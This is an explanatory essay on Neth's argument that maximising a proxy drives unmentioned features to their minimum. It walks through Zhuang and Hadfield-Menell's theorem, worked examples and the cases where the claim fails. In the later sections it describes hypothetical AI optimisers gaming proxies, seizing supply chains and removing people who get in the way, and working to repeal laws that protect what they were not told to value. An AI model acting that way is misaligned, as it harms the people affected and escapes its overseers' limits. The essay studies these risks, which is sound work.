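# Does maximising a proxy drive everything it leaves out to a minimum, and is that bad?

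## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A proxy is a simplified objective that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure or write down. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, people use step counts for health, governments use gross domestic product for welfare, and universities use citation counts for good research. Each of these measures is related to what it stands in for but leaves much of it out.

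Proxies let people make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure. They also have a bad reputation. Economists have Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour that its designers never wanted. It is less clear what exactly goes wrong in such cases, and when. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, examines one answer, which he sets out in three lines:

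1. Maximising the proxy minimises all unmentioned features.
2. That is bad.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

A *feature* is one aspect of the state of the world that comes in degrees, written as a number. There need not be an instrument that can measure it. An *unmentioned feature* is one that the proxy does not depend on. A feature is *minimised* when it takes its lowest possible value.

Neth gives the example of an academic department that wants successful research and maximises its publication count. At first this works, and the department produces more papers and more successful research. But the staff have limited hours, so eventually they can write more papers only by spending less time on something else. Since the count does not depend on how significant or original a paper is, they spend less time on making their papers significant and original. In the end they publish many variations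 of one paper, and the count keeps rising while research success falls.

The two premises need different kinds of support. We can use a mathematical model to work out where a department's hours go when it maximises its paper count. Whether the outcome is bad depends on what significance and originality are worth compared with a larger number of papers. The conclusion also follows only if "bad" means the same thing in lines 2 and 3, and writers on the subject have used the word in at least three senses.

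### From Russell's remark to Neth's paper

The intuition goes back to a short comment that Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, wrote for the online magazine Edge in late 2014. Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay Edge published that November, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the mythology around artificial intelligence does more harm than the algorithms do. Edge's editor had invited replies of up to 500 words. Russell's had appeared by 8 December, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge dated its notice *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

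Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions by the standard of a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) whose designers failed to capture what people value. He was not worried about machines becoming conscious. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted, he wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

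In another piece for Edge, he described a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. It may invent incredible technologies as it converts all the matter it can reach into paper clips, but its decisions are still, in his words, "just plain dumb". He complained that AI researchers had treated the utility function as somebody else's problem.

Russell's sentence is weaker than line 1 of the argument. He wrote "often" and "extreme" (which could mean high or low), and he offered no proof. Others took up his remark. The article *Edge instantiation* describes a system that maximises the number of smiles. The solution with the most smiles makes each one as small as possible, and nobody intended a world full of microscopic smiling faces. This example has the same structure as the department example, with size in place of significance. A post on the Alignment Forum, *dangerous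 optimisation includes variance minimisation*, questions how general the claim is. It grants that Russell is probably right where a system maximises some variables and thereby pushes them to unusual values, but it suggests that matters may be different where the variables need only reach some plausible value. The doubt is fair, but it doesn't apply to the three-line argument, which concerns only maximising.

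*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, models a person who gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the things the person cares about. It too opens with Midas, and treats his wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. Its first theorem is a version of line 1: if the robot's maximising settles on some state, then every unmentioned feature is at its lowest possible value in that state, because any resources keeping such a feature above its minimum could have gone to one that the proxy counts. The theorem drops Russell's "often" and replaces "extreme" with "lowest". Both changes depend on the model's assumptions, above all that every feature uses up resources.

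Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and the site's overall value is the sum of the four. A limit on the sum of their squares represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, as the system optimises this proxy, the overall value rises, flattens out and then falls quickly. The simulation also ends in a loss for every other pair of features the designers could have chosen.

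*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) calls its theorem "not surprising" and adds that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", so line 1 could be true and line 2 false. One NeurIPS reviewer read the paper as an attempt at a concrete theoretical model of Russell's ideas. The conference's summary of the reviews listed several concerns, including whether the results apply to real-world settings.

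Neth adopts the model, points out that nothing in it is specific to AI, and quotes Russell's remark in a footnote as the intuition behind the argument. He accepts the theorem and repeats its proof, but focuses mostly on line 2. He writes that having all unmentioned features at their minimum "has bad vibes", but that sometimes a single state maximises both the proxy and the true value. He thinks the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on is both too weak and too strong, and proposes two others.

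### The model and its terms

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature might be one person's well-being, or something global such as the amount of happiness in the world. *True utility*, written *u*, measures how good a state is, taking everything that matters into account. This value can be moral, aesthetic or prudential. True utility also determines how much of one feature is worth giving up for how much of another. That is a large assumption, since it requires a solution to the problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. Neth makes it deliberately, because his problem arises even if a correct rate of exchange exists.

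The *proxy* is the simpler function that someone maximises in place of true utility. Neth and the two computer scientists mainly study what Neth calls a *subset proxy*, which depends on only some of the features that true utility depends on. For example, publication count is a subset proxy for research success if success depends on the number of papers and on their significance and originality. A *correlated proxy* tends to rise and fall with true utility under ordinary conditions, but need not share any features with it. Someone might care only about *x* but maximise *y* because the two usually move together. A proxy can also depend on every feature that matters but weigh them wrongly, for example by giving equal weight to two features that deserve unequal weights.

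Limited resources restrict which states anyone can bring about. A *cost function*, written *c*, gives the resources each state requires. Each feature has a *lower bound*, the lowest value it can take. A state is *feasible* if its cost is within the resource limit and no feature is below its lower bound. The proxy and the cost function are both continuous and strictly increasing, so the proxy rises with each feature it depends on, and the cost rises with every feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility also rises with every feature, so more of any feature is better, other things equal.

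Optimisation starts from a state called the *status quo* and moves the world through feasible states towards one where the proxy is as high as is feasible. The model includes no assumptions about the route or the speed, so Neth and his predecessors prove results about the long run. A department that raises its publication count for a year or two may never get near the end state. The basic model also includes no uncertainty, so everyone knows how optimisation will change the state of the world.

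Neth borrows the term *proxy failure* from John and colleagues (2024). It means that true utility eventually falls as the proxy is pushed up. In the typical picture, both rise together for a while before true utility starts to fall. Neth also allows for cases in which true utility falls from the start.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth's smallest example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, each with a lower bound of 0. True utility is *x* + *y*, so a unit of happiness is worth the same as a unit of beauty. The resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the last. Raising happiness from 2 to 3 takes 4 units of resources, and raising it from 3 to 4 takes 8.

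Suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is *x* alone. The world starts at (3, 3), which costs 16 of the 20 units available. Here is one path that the optimisation could take:

| State (*x*, *y*) | Cost of happiness | Cost of beauty | Total cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 12 | 8 | 20 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 18 | 2 | 20 | 5.17 |
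| (4.25, 0) | 19 | 1 | 20 | 4.25 |

The first step uses the 4 spare units of resources to increase happiness and leaves beauty unchanged, so true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, no resources are spare, and happiness can increase only if beauty falls. Lowering beauty from 3 to 2 frees 4 units of resources, but happiness now takes more resources to raise, so they add only 0.42 to it. Lowering beauty from 2 to 1 frees 2 units, which add 0.17, and lowering it from 1 to 0 frees 1 unit, which adds 0.08.

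Somebody maximising the proxy accepts all three exchanges because each raises *x*, although somebody judging by true utility would refuse them. The path stops at (4.25, 0) only because beauty has reached its lower bound.

The best feasible state divides the resources evenly, with 10 units for each feature, giving (3.32, 3.32) and a true utility of 6.64. The path in the table never reaches it. A different path from (3, 3) could pass through it, since happiness would rise from 3 to 3.32, but would not stay there because the proxy can still rise above 3.32.

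### Three senses of "bad"

The end state (4.25, 0) is bad in more than one way, and the differences matter for what the argument can show.

The outcome is *not the best attainable*. True utility ends at 4.25 when 6.64 was possible, a shortfall of about 2.4. This is the mildest of the complaints, and it isn't by itself a reason to avoid maximising the proxy, since most things people do fall short of the best attainable state. If the realistic alternative is to do nothing, the relevant comparison is with the current state of the world.

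When the world starts at (3, 3), the end state is also *worse than the status quo*, by 1.75. This verdict depends on the starting point. Neth moves the start to (2, 2), where true utility is 4, and leaves everything else unchanged. Maximising happiness still ends at (4.25, 0), with beauty minimised and true utility far below the best attainable, but the world is now slightly better off than when it started. True utility may have been higher along the way. A path that first raises happiness alone passes through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, before true utility declines. So true utility can fall a long way from its peak without ending below its starting level. But an end state worse than the status quo is always below the best attainable, because the status quo is itself a feasible state.

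The most alarming sense is *worse than any given level*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem "*u*-costly" when maximising the proxy must eventually bring true utility to *u* or below. Their main result gives a condition under which this holds for every *u*, provided that the lower bounds are low enough. In an Imbue interview, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell said informally that under any fixed proxy, either certain features end up at a minimum or, if the environment imposes no limit, overall utility falls without bound.

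In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, both lower bounds are 0, so true utility cannot fall below 0 and the outcome is not a disaster of that kind. If only beauty's lower bound were changed to −10, with negative values standing for ugliness, maximising happiness would end with a true utility of about −5.7. With a bound of −100, it would end at about −95.7. Happiness would gain almost nothing in return, since even the whole budget of 20 units could not raise it above 4.32.

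## Why would maximising a proxy push unmentioned features to their minimum?

In Neth's example, beauty fell to its lower bound because every unit of it used resources that could have raised happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same happens with any number of features, so maximising a proxy that covers 999 of 1,000 features still pushes the last one to its minimum. The proof is only a few lines long, and its assumptions are the most interesting part.

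### What the optimiser does

The optimiser in the model is a robot, which stands for any AI system and changes the state of the world continuously over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it works except that in the long run it brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. The robot may therefore lower the proxy for a while or waste resources along the way.

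A state *s* is feasible if *c*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *s*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every feature *i*, where *c* is the cost function and *b*ᵢ is the feature's lower bound. (In the happiness and beauty example, *c* is 2^*x* + 2^*y* − 20.) A function is *strictly increasing* in a feature if raising that feature by any amount, while the others stay the same, raises the function's value. The cost is strictly increasing in every feature, the proxy is strictly increasing in every feature it mentions, and both are continuous.

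Theorem 1 then holds that if the robot's path settles on some state *s*\*, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in *s*\*.

### The proof, step by step

Neth gives a fuller version of the original paper's proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose the path settles on *s*\* and some unmentioned feature *k* is above its lower bound there.

1. Lower *k* by an amount ε, small enough that *k* stays above its bound. The cost falls, because it is strictly increasing in *k*. The proxy keeps its value, because it does not depend on *k*.
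2. Some resources are now spare. Pick any feature *j* that the proxy mentions and raise it by an amount δ. Since the cost is continuous, a small enough rise in *j* adds only a small cost, so some δ greater than 0 fits within the spare resources.
3. The new state is feasible. It also has a higher proxy value than *s*\*, because the proxy is strictly increasing in *j*.
4. So *s*\* does not maximise the proxy. But the robot brings the proxy to its highest feasible value in the long run, and since the proxy is continuous, a state on which the path settles must have that value. This is a contradiction, so *k* cannot be above its bound.

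The argument holds whatever the sizes of ε and δ. A department could give up a great deal of significance for a tiny increase in its paper count, and the proxy would still go up.

None of these steps uses true utility, so the theorem holds whatever people value. Neth points out that true utility need not even increase with each feature. The proof also works under weaker assumptions than the model's. The proxy need only be strictly increasing in one mentioned feature that always has room to rise. And since the proof deals with one unmentioned feature at a time, the theorem holds for any unmentioned feature in which the cost is strictly increasing, even if the cost is not strictly increasing in the others.

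The two remaining conditions are that the proxy omits a feature and that this feature shares a budget with one the proxy mentions. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes the losses from optimising an incomplete proxy as "a consequence of incompleteness and shared resources".

### The recommendation website in numbers

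In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation website, true utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and the squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. The paper gives no lower bounds for the example, so suppose that no feature can fall below 0.

Take a site with revenue 7, engagement quality 7, diversity 1 and well-being 1. The squares add up to 100, which uses all the site's resources. True utility, the sum of all four, is 16, and a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement quality is 14. If the site lowers diversity from 1 to 0.5, it frees 0.75 units of resources, which is enough to raise revenue to about 7.05. This raises the proxy to 14.05 but lowers true utility to 15.55.

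The exchanges continue until diversity and well-being are both 0. Revenue and engagement quality then share the whole budget, and their sum is highest when they are equal, at √50 ≈ 7.07 each, which leaves true utility at about 14.1.

The same calculation works for a proxy that gives equal weight to any *J* of the four features. Each mentioned feature ends at 10/√*J* and the others end at 0, so true utility ends at *J* × 10/√*J* = 10√*J*.

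| Features in the proxy (*J*) | Final level of each mentioned feature | Final true utility | Shortfall from the best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

With all four features included, the proxy is the same as true utility and the site reaches the best attainable state. With fewer, each feature added to the proxy raises true utility, but any feature still missing ends at 0. Changing the weights doesn't alter this. If revenue counts three times as much as engagement quality, revenue ends at 9.49 and engagement quality at 3.16, while diversity and well-being still end at 0, for a true utility of about 12.6.

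Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the site starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, the site uses 80 of the 100 units and has a true utility of 16. Maximising revenue plus engagement quality then lowers true utility by 1.9.

### The same website with lower bounds below zero

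The lower bounds of 0 matter because a sum of squares is strictly increasing in the features only when none of them is negative. Raising a feature from −3 to −2, for example, reduces its square from 9 to 4, which lowers the sum.

Suppose well-being can fall to −10, with negative values standing for harm to the community. Step 1 of the proof now fails when well-being is at 0, because lowering it further would use resources instead of freeing them. A system that maximised revenue plus engagement quality would leave well-being at 0, ten units above its minimum. True utility would again end at 14.1, however low that minimum was.

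This is a problem for how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example. They attribute the losses in their simulation to their second theorem, under which true utility ends below any given level if the lower bounds are low enough. That cannot happen when the cost is a sum of squares. Neth's cost function, a sum of powers of 2, is strictly increasing for negative numbers too, so beauty does fall to whatever bound he sets.

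The realistic kind of cost function depends on the feature. A website that stops moderating abuse saves money while its community gets worse, perhaps well past the point where people would be better off without the site. But organising a harassment campaign takes effort that the site could spend on selling advertisements.

### How near the maximum the damage happens

Theorem 1 describes only the end state of optimisation, and the recommendation example shows how much can depend on the final steps before it. Suppose the proxy is revenue alone, the site always uses its full budget, and the other three features are equal to one another.

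| Level of each of the other three features | Revenue | Share of maximum revenue | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 20 |
| 3 | 8.54 | 85% | 17.5 |
| 2 | 9.38 | 94% | 15.4 |
| 1 | 9.85 | 98% | 12.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Raising revenue from 5 to 8.54 lowers true utility by 2.5. The final increase, from 9.85 to 10, lowers it by more than 2.5. A site that stopped at 94% of maximum revenue would keep the other three features at 2 each and lose less than half as much true utility as a site that went all the way to the maximum.

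*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that includes the strength of optimisation, *k*. The optimiser produces a probability distribution over states, which concentrates on the highest-scoring states as *k* grows. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's initial probability by *e* raised to the power of *k* times the state's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

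For example, suppose the last two rows of the table are the only states and start out equally likely. Their revenues differ by only 0.15. With *k* = 1, the state with maximum revenue has a probability of 54%, up from 50% at the start. With *k* = 10 it has 82%, and with *k* = 100 practically all of the probability. So a weak optimiser would often leave the unmentioned features above their minimum, even though the limit as *k* grows is the same as in Theorem 1.

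### Paths that never settle

The theorem applies only if the path settles on some state, and there is more than one way for it not to.

The robot can drive an unmentioned feature to its minimum even if it never settles on one state. Suppose that each unit of revenue, engagement quality or diversity takes one unit of resources, that the budget is 10, and that the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Every split of the 10 units between revenue and engagement quality is equally good by the proxy, so the robot could move resources back and forth between them forever. Diversity still goes to 0, because the first three steps of the proof apply to any state that maximises the proxy.

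In other cases the proxy has no maximum. If beauty had no lower bound in Neth's example, it would fall forever but always use some of the budget, so happiness would approach 4.32 without reaching it. Hadfield-Menell mentioned this unbounded outcome in his Imbue interview.

But a proxy without a maximum can also leave an unmentioned feature untouched. Suppose the first unit of *x* costs half a unit of resources, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so that the total cost of *x* always rises but never reaches 1. Let each unit of *y* cost one unit of resources, with a lower bound of 0 on *y*, and let the budget be 3. This cost function is continuous and strictly increasing in both features, as the model requires. If the proxy is *x*, the robot can raise it without limit while *y* stays at 2. Lowering *y* would still free resources, but the robot doesn't need them to keep raising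 *x*.

So the condition that the path settles matters. Neth excludes this last case by assuming that the set of feasible states is bounded, so no feature can rise forever on a finite budget. That assumption seems reasonable for hours of work or users' attention, but less obviously so for things that keep getting cheaper to copy.

A path can also settle on a good state. Suppose a charity divides its money between two programmes, one of which always does twice as much good per pound. Maximising a proxy that counts only spending on the better programme cuts the other's budget to 0, which is the best way to divide the money. The theorem does not involve true utility, so it cannot establish that the end state is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede.

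### Is the theorem too easy?

A NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could easily infer that more was happening than really was. Theorem 1 sounds close to a truism in the reviewer's plain restatement: if moving in a certain direction always increases what can be gained by moving in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far as possible in that direction.

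The reviewer also found the setting unnatural and too restricted to apply directly to any real problem in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. The reviewer recommended simpler functions, more pictures and fewer arguments in the supplement. In the submitted version, the short proof of Theorem 1 was in that supplement, titled *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). The reviewer raised the score to 7 after the authors promised to simplify the functions. The published paper keeps the general functions in its theorems, but moves the proof to the main text and adds the recommendation example, which uses simple functions.

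Another reviewer objected that the paper did not justify assuming that true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. This may be a fair complaint about other parts of the paper, but Theorem 1 does not use that assumption.

The first reviewer is right about the mathematics, because the conclusion follows in a few lines once we grant that every feature uses up resources that the proxy could use. The proof assumes that the proxy strictly increases with the features it mentions, and that cost strictly increases with every feature. The first assumption is easy to check, because somebody writes the proxy down. The second is a claim about the world, and it can be true of one feature and false of another. In the academic department, making a paper more significant takes hours that could go into writing another paper. But being polite to colleagues may take no extra time, in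 which case maximising the paper count gives the department no reason to be rude.

The theorem is therefore useful even if it is easy, because it identifies the fact to look for. Russell predicted extreme values without giving a mechanism. Rohin Shah described the mechanism in his Alignment Newsletter entry on the paper: the AI system takes any resources that were supporting the omitted feature and uses them elsewhere. That explains why the feature goes down rather than up, and why the prediction does not apply where there are no such resources. According to the NeurIPS summary of the reviews, the paper's technical contributions outweighed the doubts about its application to the real world. The summary also included a call for more theory papers that raise discussion by "formalizing accepted lore".

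## When do unmentioned features stay above their minimum?

We can drop Theorem 1's few assumptions one at a time and see what happens to the feature that the proxy leaves out. In many of these cases the feature stays above its lower bound, but often only because it is useful to the optimiser or because something else happens to keep it there.

### Features that take no resources

If Neth's example of happiness and beauty had a third feature, *z*, that ranged from 0 to 10 and took no resources at any level, the budget would still be 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising happiness would still put *x* at 4.25 and *y* at 0, but *z* could take any value in its range, because lowering it would free no resources for raising *x*.

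The robot in the basic model can be wasteful, so it might ruin *z* for no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later exclude this by assuming *efficiency*. An efficient robot never makes a change if a smaller one would have given it at least as high a proxy value. It leaves *z* at its status quo value, because changing *z* wouldn't raise the proxy value.

### Features that help the proxy

Suppose a factory manager maximises output *x*, and the proxy omits the workers' health *h*. Both have a lower bound of 0. A state is feasible if *x* + *h* − 4√*h* ≤ 0, so the highest possible output at a given level of health is 4√*h* − *h*. The first term is what the workers can produce, which rises with their health, and the second is the output the factory gives up to keep them healthy.

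| Health (*h*) | Highest possible output (*x*) | Output plus health |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 |

The manager keeps health at 4, well above its minimum, because sick workers produce little. The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because the cost is not strictly increasing in health. Below 4, better health raises output by more than it costs, so lowering health frees no resources. If the factory starts with health at 1, maximising output makes the workers healthier.

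But the manager keeps health only at the level that maximises output, *h* = 4. Anyone who gives health any weight of its own would want more. If true utility is *x* + *h*, the best state is *h* = 16 with no output. That odd result comes from valuing a unit of health as much as a unit of output. Someone who values it a third as much would choose *h* = 9 and *x* = 3. The manager would refuse even to raise health from 4 to 5, although this would lower output by less than 0.06.

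An unmentioned feature is also protected only while it helps raise the proxy. Suppose the factory can buy machines that need no healthy workers, and that with them any state with *x* + *h* ≤ 5 is feasible. The manager buys them because they raise the maximum output from 4 to 5, and health falls to 0. With the machines, every unit of health uses resources that could have gone to output, so the proof applies again.

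### Extreme values and lowest values

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, his reply to Lanier, wrote of "extreme values", which can be high or low. Pollution can go to a high extreme. Suppose that a firm can release up to 10 units of pollution *w*, that each unit saves it one unit of resources, and that its budget for happiness *x* is 2^*x* ≤ 10 + *w*. Maximising *x* now pushes *w* to its highest value, 10, because raising *w* frees resources. The earlier proof still works with one sign reversed.

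We could describe the same firm by its cleanliness, 10 − *w*, which falls to 0. So whether the extreme is high or low depends partly on the choice of label. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume both that more of each feature takes more resources and that more of it is better. The first assumption makes Russell's "extreme" the lowest value, and the second makes that value seem bad.

Cleanliness satisfies both assumptions. Health in the factory, when it is below 4, satisfies only the second, and no relabelling makes it satisfy both. If we measure illness instead, the first assumption holds, because more illness takes more resources, and so the manager reduces it. But the second fails, because less illness is better.

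An unmentioned feature can also end up in the middle of its range. If a linear function has a maximum over a polygon, it reaches that maximum at a corner, but the corner need not be an extreme for every variable. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 2), which is a version of the factory with straight edges, *x* is highest at (4, 2), where *y* is halfway between its lowest and highest values. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore goes too far when it says that the fundamental theorem of linear programming makes Russell's claim certain for a linear function over a convex polygonal region. The page adds that a similar result tends to hold in practice elsewhere.

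### Proxies that can be satisfied

The theorem does not cover a proxy that stops rising once there is enough of a feature. Many ordinary goals are like this. For example, someone who wants a full tank of petrol has no use for more once the tank is full.

In the example of happiness and beauty, let the proxy be min(*x*, 2), which counts happiness *x* only up to 2. Every feasible state with happiness of at least 2 maximises this proxy. A happiness of 2 takes 4 of the 20 units and leaves 16, so beauty may end anywhere from 0 to 4. An efficient robot that starts with happiness at 1 and beauty at 3 raises happiness to 2, leaves beauty at 3 and stops.

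A wasteful optimiser might stop at (2, 0), where true utility is 2, lower than the 4.25 that comes from maximising happiness itself. When the proxy can be satisfied, the optimiser has no reason to keep taking resources away from beauty once it has done so, but it still has no reason to leave them there.

Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, argued that limited goals of this kind are less limited than they look. He uses the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no extra score for filling a second cauldron. But if it maximises its *expected* score and is only 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full (it might have a leak, for example), it will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly.

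Suppose that the score is 1 if happiness ends at 2 or more and 0 otherwise, and that bad luck may first subtract something from happiness. The probability of losing more than *d* is 1 in 100^*d*, which is 1% for a loss greater than 1 and 0.01% for a loss greater than 2. At the best feasible state, (3.32, 3.32), the chance of success is 99.77%. At (4.25, 0), it is 99.997%. A robot that maximises the expected score therefore gives up all the beauty to raise the chance of success by about 0.2 of a percentage point. It does so because the expected score keeps rising with *x*, even though the score itself stops rising once final happiness reaches 2.

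The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a doubt about Russell and resolves it in a similar way. In its example, an AI must keep widget production at some ordinary level and loses points equal to the square of any deviation. The expected loss is then the squared distance between average production and the target, plus the variance of production. The AI can bring the first part to 0 by doing its job in the normal way, but random events keep the variance above 0, so it gains from anything that makes production more predictable. The post suggests that the AI might build excess capacity, take over its supply chains and eventually remove people who could get in the way.

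Both arguments require that the system maximises an expected value and that becoming more certain takes resources that supported something else. The second condition is less likely to hold for a broom that can only pour water, because it has few ways to become more certain.

A different design might avoid the first condition. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that flattening the reward is not enough when a system has a single objective, because the system still tries to maximise a utility that rises slowly. It suggests a utility that falls once the system has received a satisfactory amount. With a proxy that peaks at *x* = 2, the robot would have a reason not to keep increasing happiness, but beauty could still end anywhere from 0 to 4.

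*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) changes the optimiser instead. With a single criterion, its agent receives an interval and aims for an expected total inside it. In the example with bad luck, an agent whose interval runs from 99% to 99.9% would keep happiness between 3 and 3.5 and have no reason to raise it further. Beauty could then be as high as 3.58, but the interval doesn't require this.

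### When nothing is scarce

In the earlier example of a proxy without a maximum, *x* could rise forever but *y* was still scarce. With some cost functions, no feature is scarce. One example is −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*), where a state is feasible if its cost is 0 or less. Raising either feature always raises the cost, as the model requires. But the cost starts at −2 when both features are 0 and never reaches 0, so every state is feasible.

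So every state above the lower bounds is feasible. Someone maximising *x* can raise it without limit while *y* stays at 3 or rises too. Theorem 1 again does not apply, because the path never converges.

We have to assume separately that the feasible set is bounded. Neth treats this in a footnote as a fact about the model, but it does not follow from his other assumptions, because the cost function above is continuous and strictly increasing and its feasible set is unbounded. For one of their other results, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that each further unit of a feature adds at least some fixed amount to the cost. If that amount is 0.1 and there are 3 units of resources to spare, no feature can rise more than 30 units above its lower bound, so every proxy has a maximum.

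It is hard to think of real cases in which nothing is scarce. Software is almost free to copy, but the time and attention of the people who use it are limited. A budget that grows without limit over a century is still limited this year, and if somebody cuts a feature to nothing this year, later abundance may not bring it back, as when a species goes extinct.

### Limited control

In the model, only the robot changes the world. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed this when considering a remedy from the paper, which requires the robot to keep all unmentioned features constant. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy doesn't include its height, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree. The reviewer concluded that the remedy works only in a static environment. Features that change by themselves are also a problem for line 1, because they may not stay where an optimiser puts them.

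Suppose a forest grows by one unit each year and a timber company can cut at most half of it each year. If the forest starts at 3 units, it grows to 4 and the company cuts it to 2. The next year it grows to 3 and the company cuts it to 1.5. Over time, it approaches 2 units before each cutting and 1 unit after. The forest never reaches 0, even though the company cuts as much as it can every year.

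Other people can also keep an unmentioned feature above its minimum. If a law reserves 8 of the 20 units in Neth's example for beauty, an optimiser that controls only the other 12 raises happiness to 3.58, while beauty stays at 3. A version of Theorem 1 still holds, because beauty falls to the lowest level that the optimiser can bring about, which the law has raised from 0 to 3.

But the optimiser may be able to change the law. If a campaign for repeal takes 2 units of resources and beauty then falls to 0, where it uses 1 unit, the remaining 17 go to happiness, which rises to 4.09. The proxy therefore gives the optimiser a reason to remove whatever protects beauty, as well as to lower beauty itself. Whether the law stays in place depends on how much the optimiser can influence.

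*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different model, which measures how much information a proxy carries about the true reward, and finds that limits on capability matter there too. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. But for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent does better than the present level. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". It does not show that a designer would find such a proxy, and the benefit may disappear as the agent becomes more capable.

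Neth accepts that other causes might stop an optimiser from minimising every unmentioned feature, and that this lack of control might prevent proxy failure. But he argues that it would be unwise to rely on this. Outside changes can also do harm, for example by moving the world to a state where the proxy no longer rises with true utility. They would need "a kind of pre-established harmony" to work in our favour every time. In the forest example, a drought could do the same damage as the company.

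This is good advice, but line 1 is still false as a general claim, because maximising the proxy does not minimise a feature that other people or natural processes keep above its minimum. Neth's reply applies best to protection that nobody arranged, such as a lucky run of rainy years. It applies less well to a law that a court enforces, because people can judge how strong the law is.

### Optimisation that falls short of the maximum

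Few real optimisers reach the maximum. Soares gives his broom a procedure called "sorta-argmax", which picks the action with the highest expected score among those it has had time to evaluate.

How much this helps beauty depends on how many options the optimiser evaluates. Suppose it evaluates random divisions of the 20 units, each equally likely to give happiness any amount from 1 to 19 units, and picks the one that gives happiness the most.

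| Options examined | Average units for happiness in the chosen option | Units left for beauty | Beauty at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 1.49 |
| 99 | 18.82 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 999 | 18.98 | 1.02 | 0.03 |

Beauty never quite reaches 0, so line 1 is strictly false of this optimiser. But most of the beauty is gone after 99 options, and a more powerful computer would leave even less.

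A different kind of optimiser *satisfices*, which means it stops as soon as it finds an option that is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes up Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that human and artificial agents satisfice because their limited information, computing power and time generally prevent them from computing the best policy. If "good enough" means at least 10 units for happiness, our optimiser stops at the first such option, which leaves 5.5 units for beauty on average. More computing power helps it find that option sooner but does not change the average.

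People who say that real agents only satisfice may mean that agents take the best option they can find, or that they stop at a fixed standard. The first kind of agent moves towards the end state in Theorem 1, but the second need not. Limited computing power is at least as much evidence for the first kind as for the second.

### Are AI systems maximisers?

To apply the three-line argument to AI systems, we need some reason to think they maximise anything. Neth notes that whether they do is controversial and sets the debate aside.

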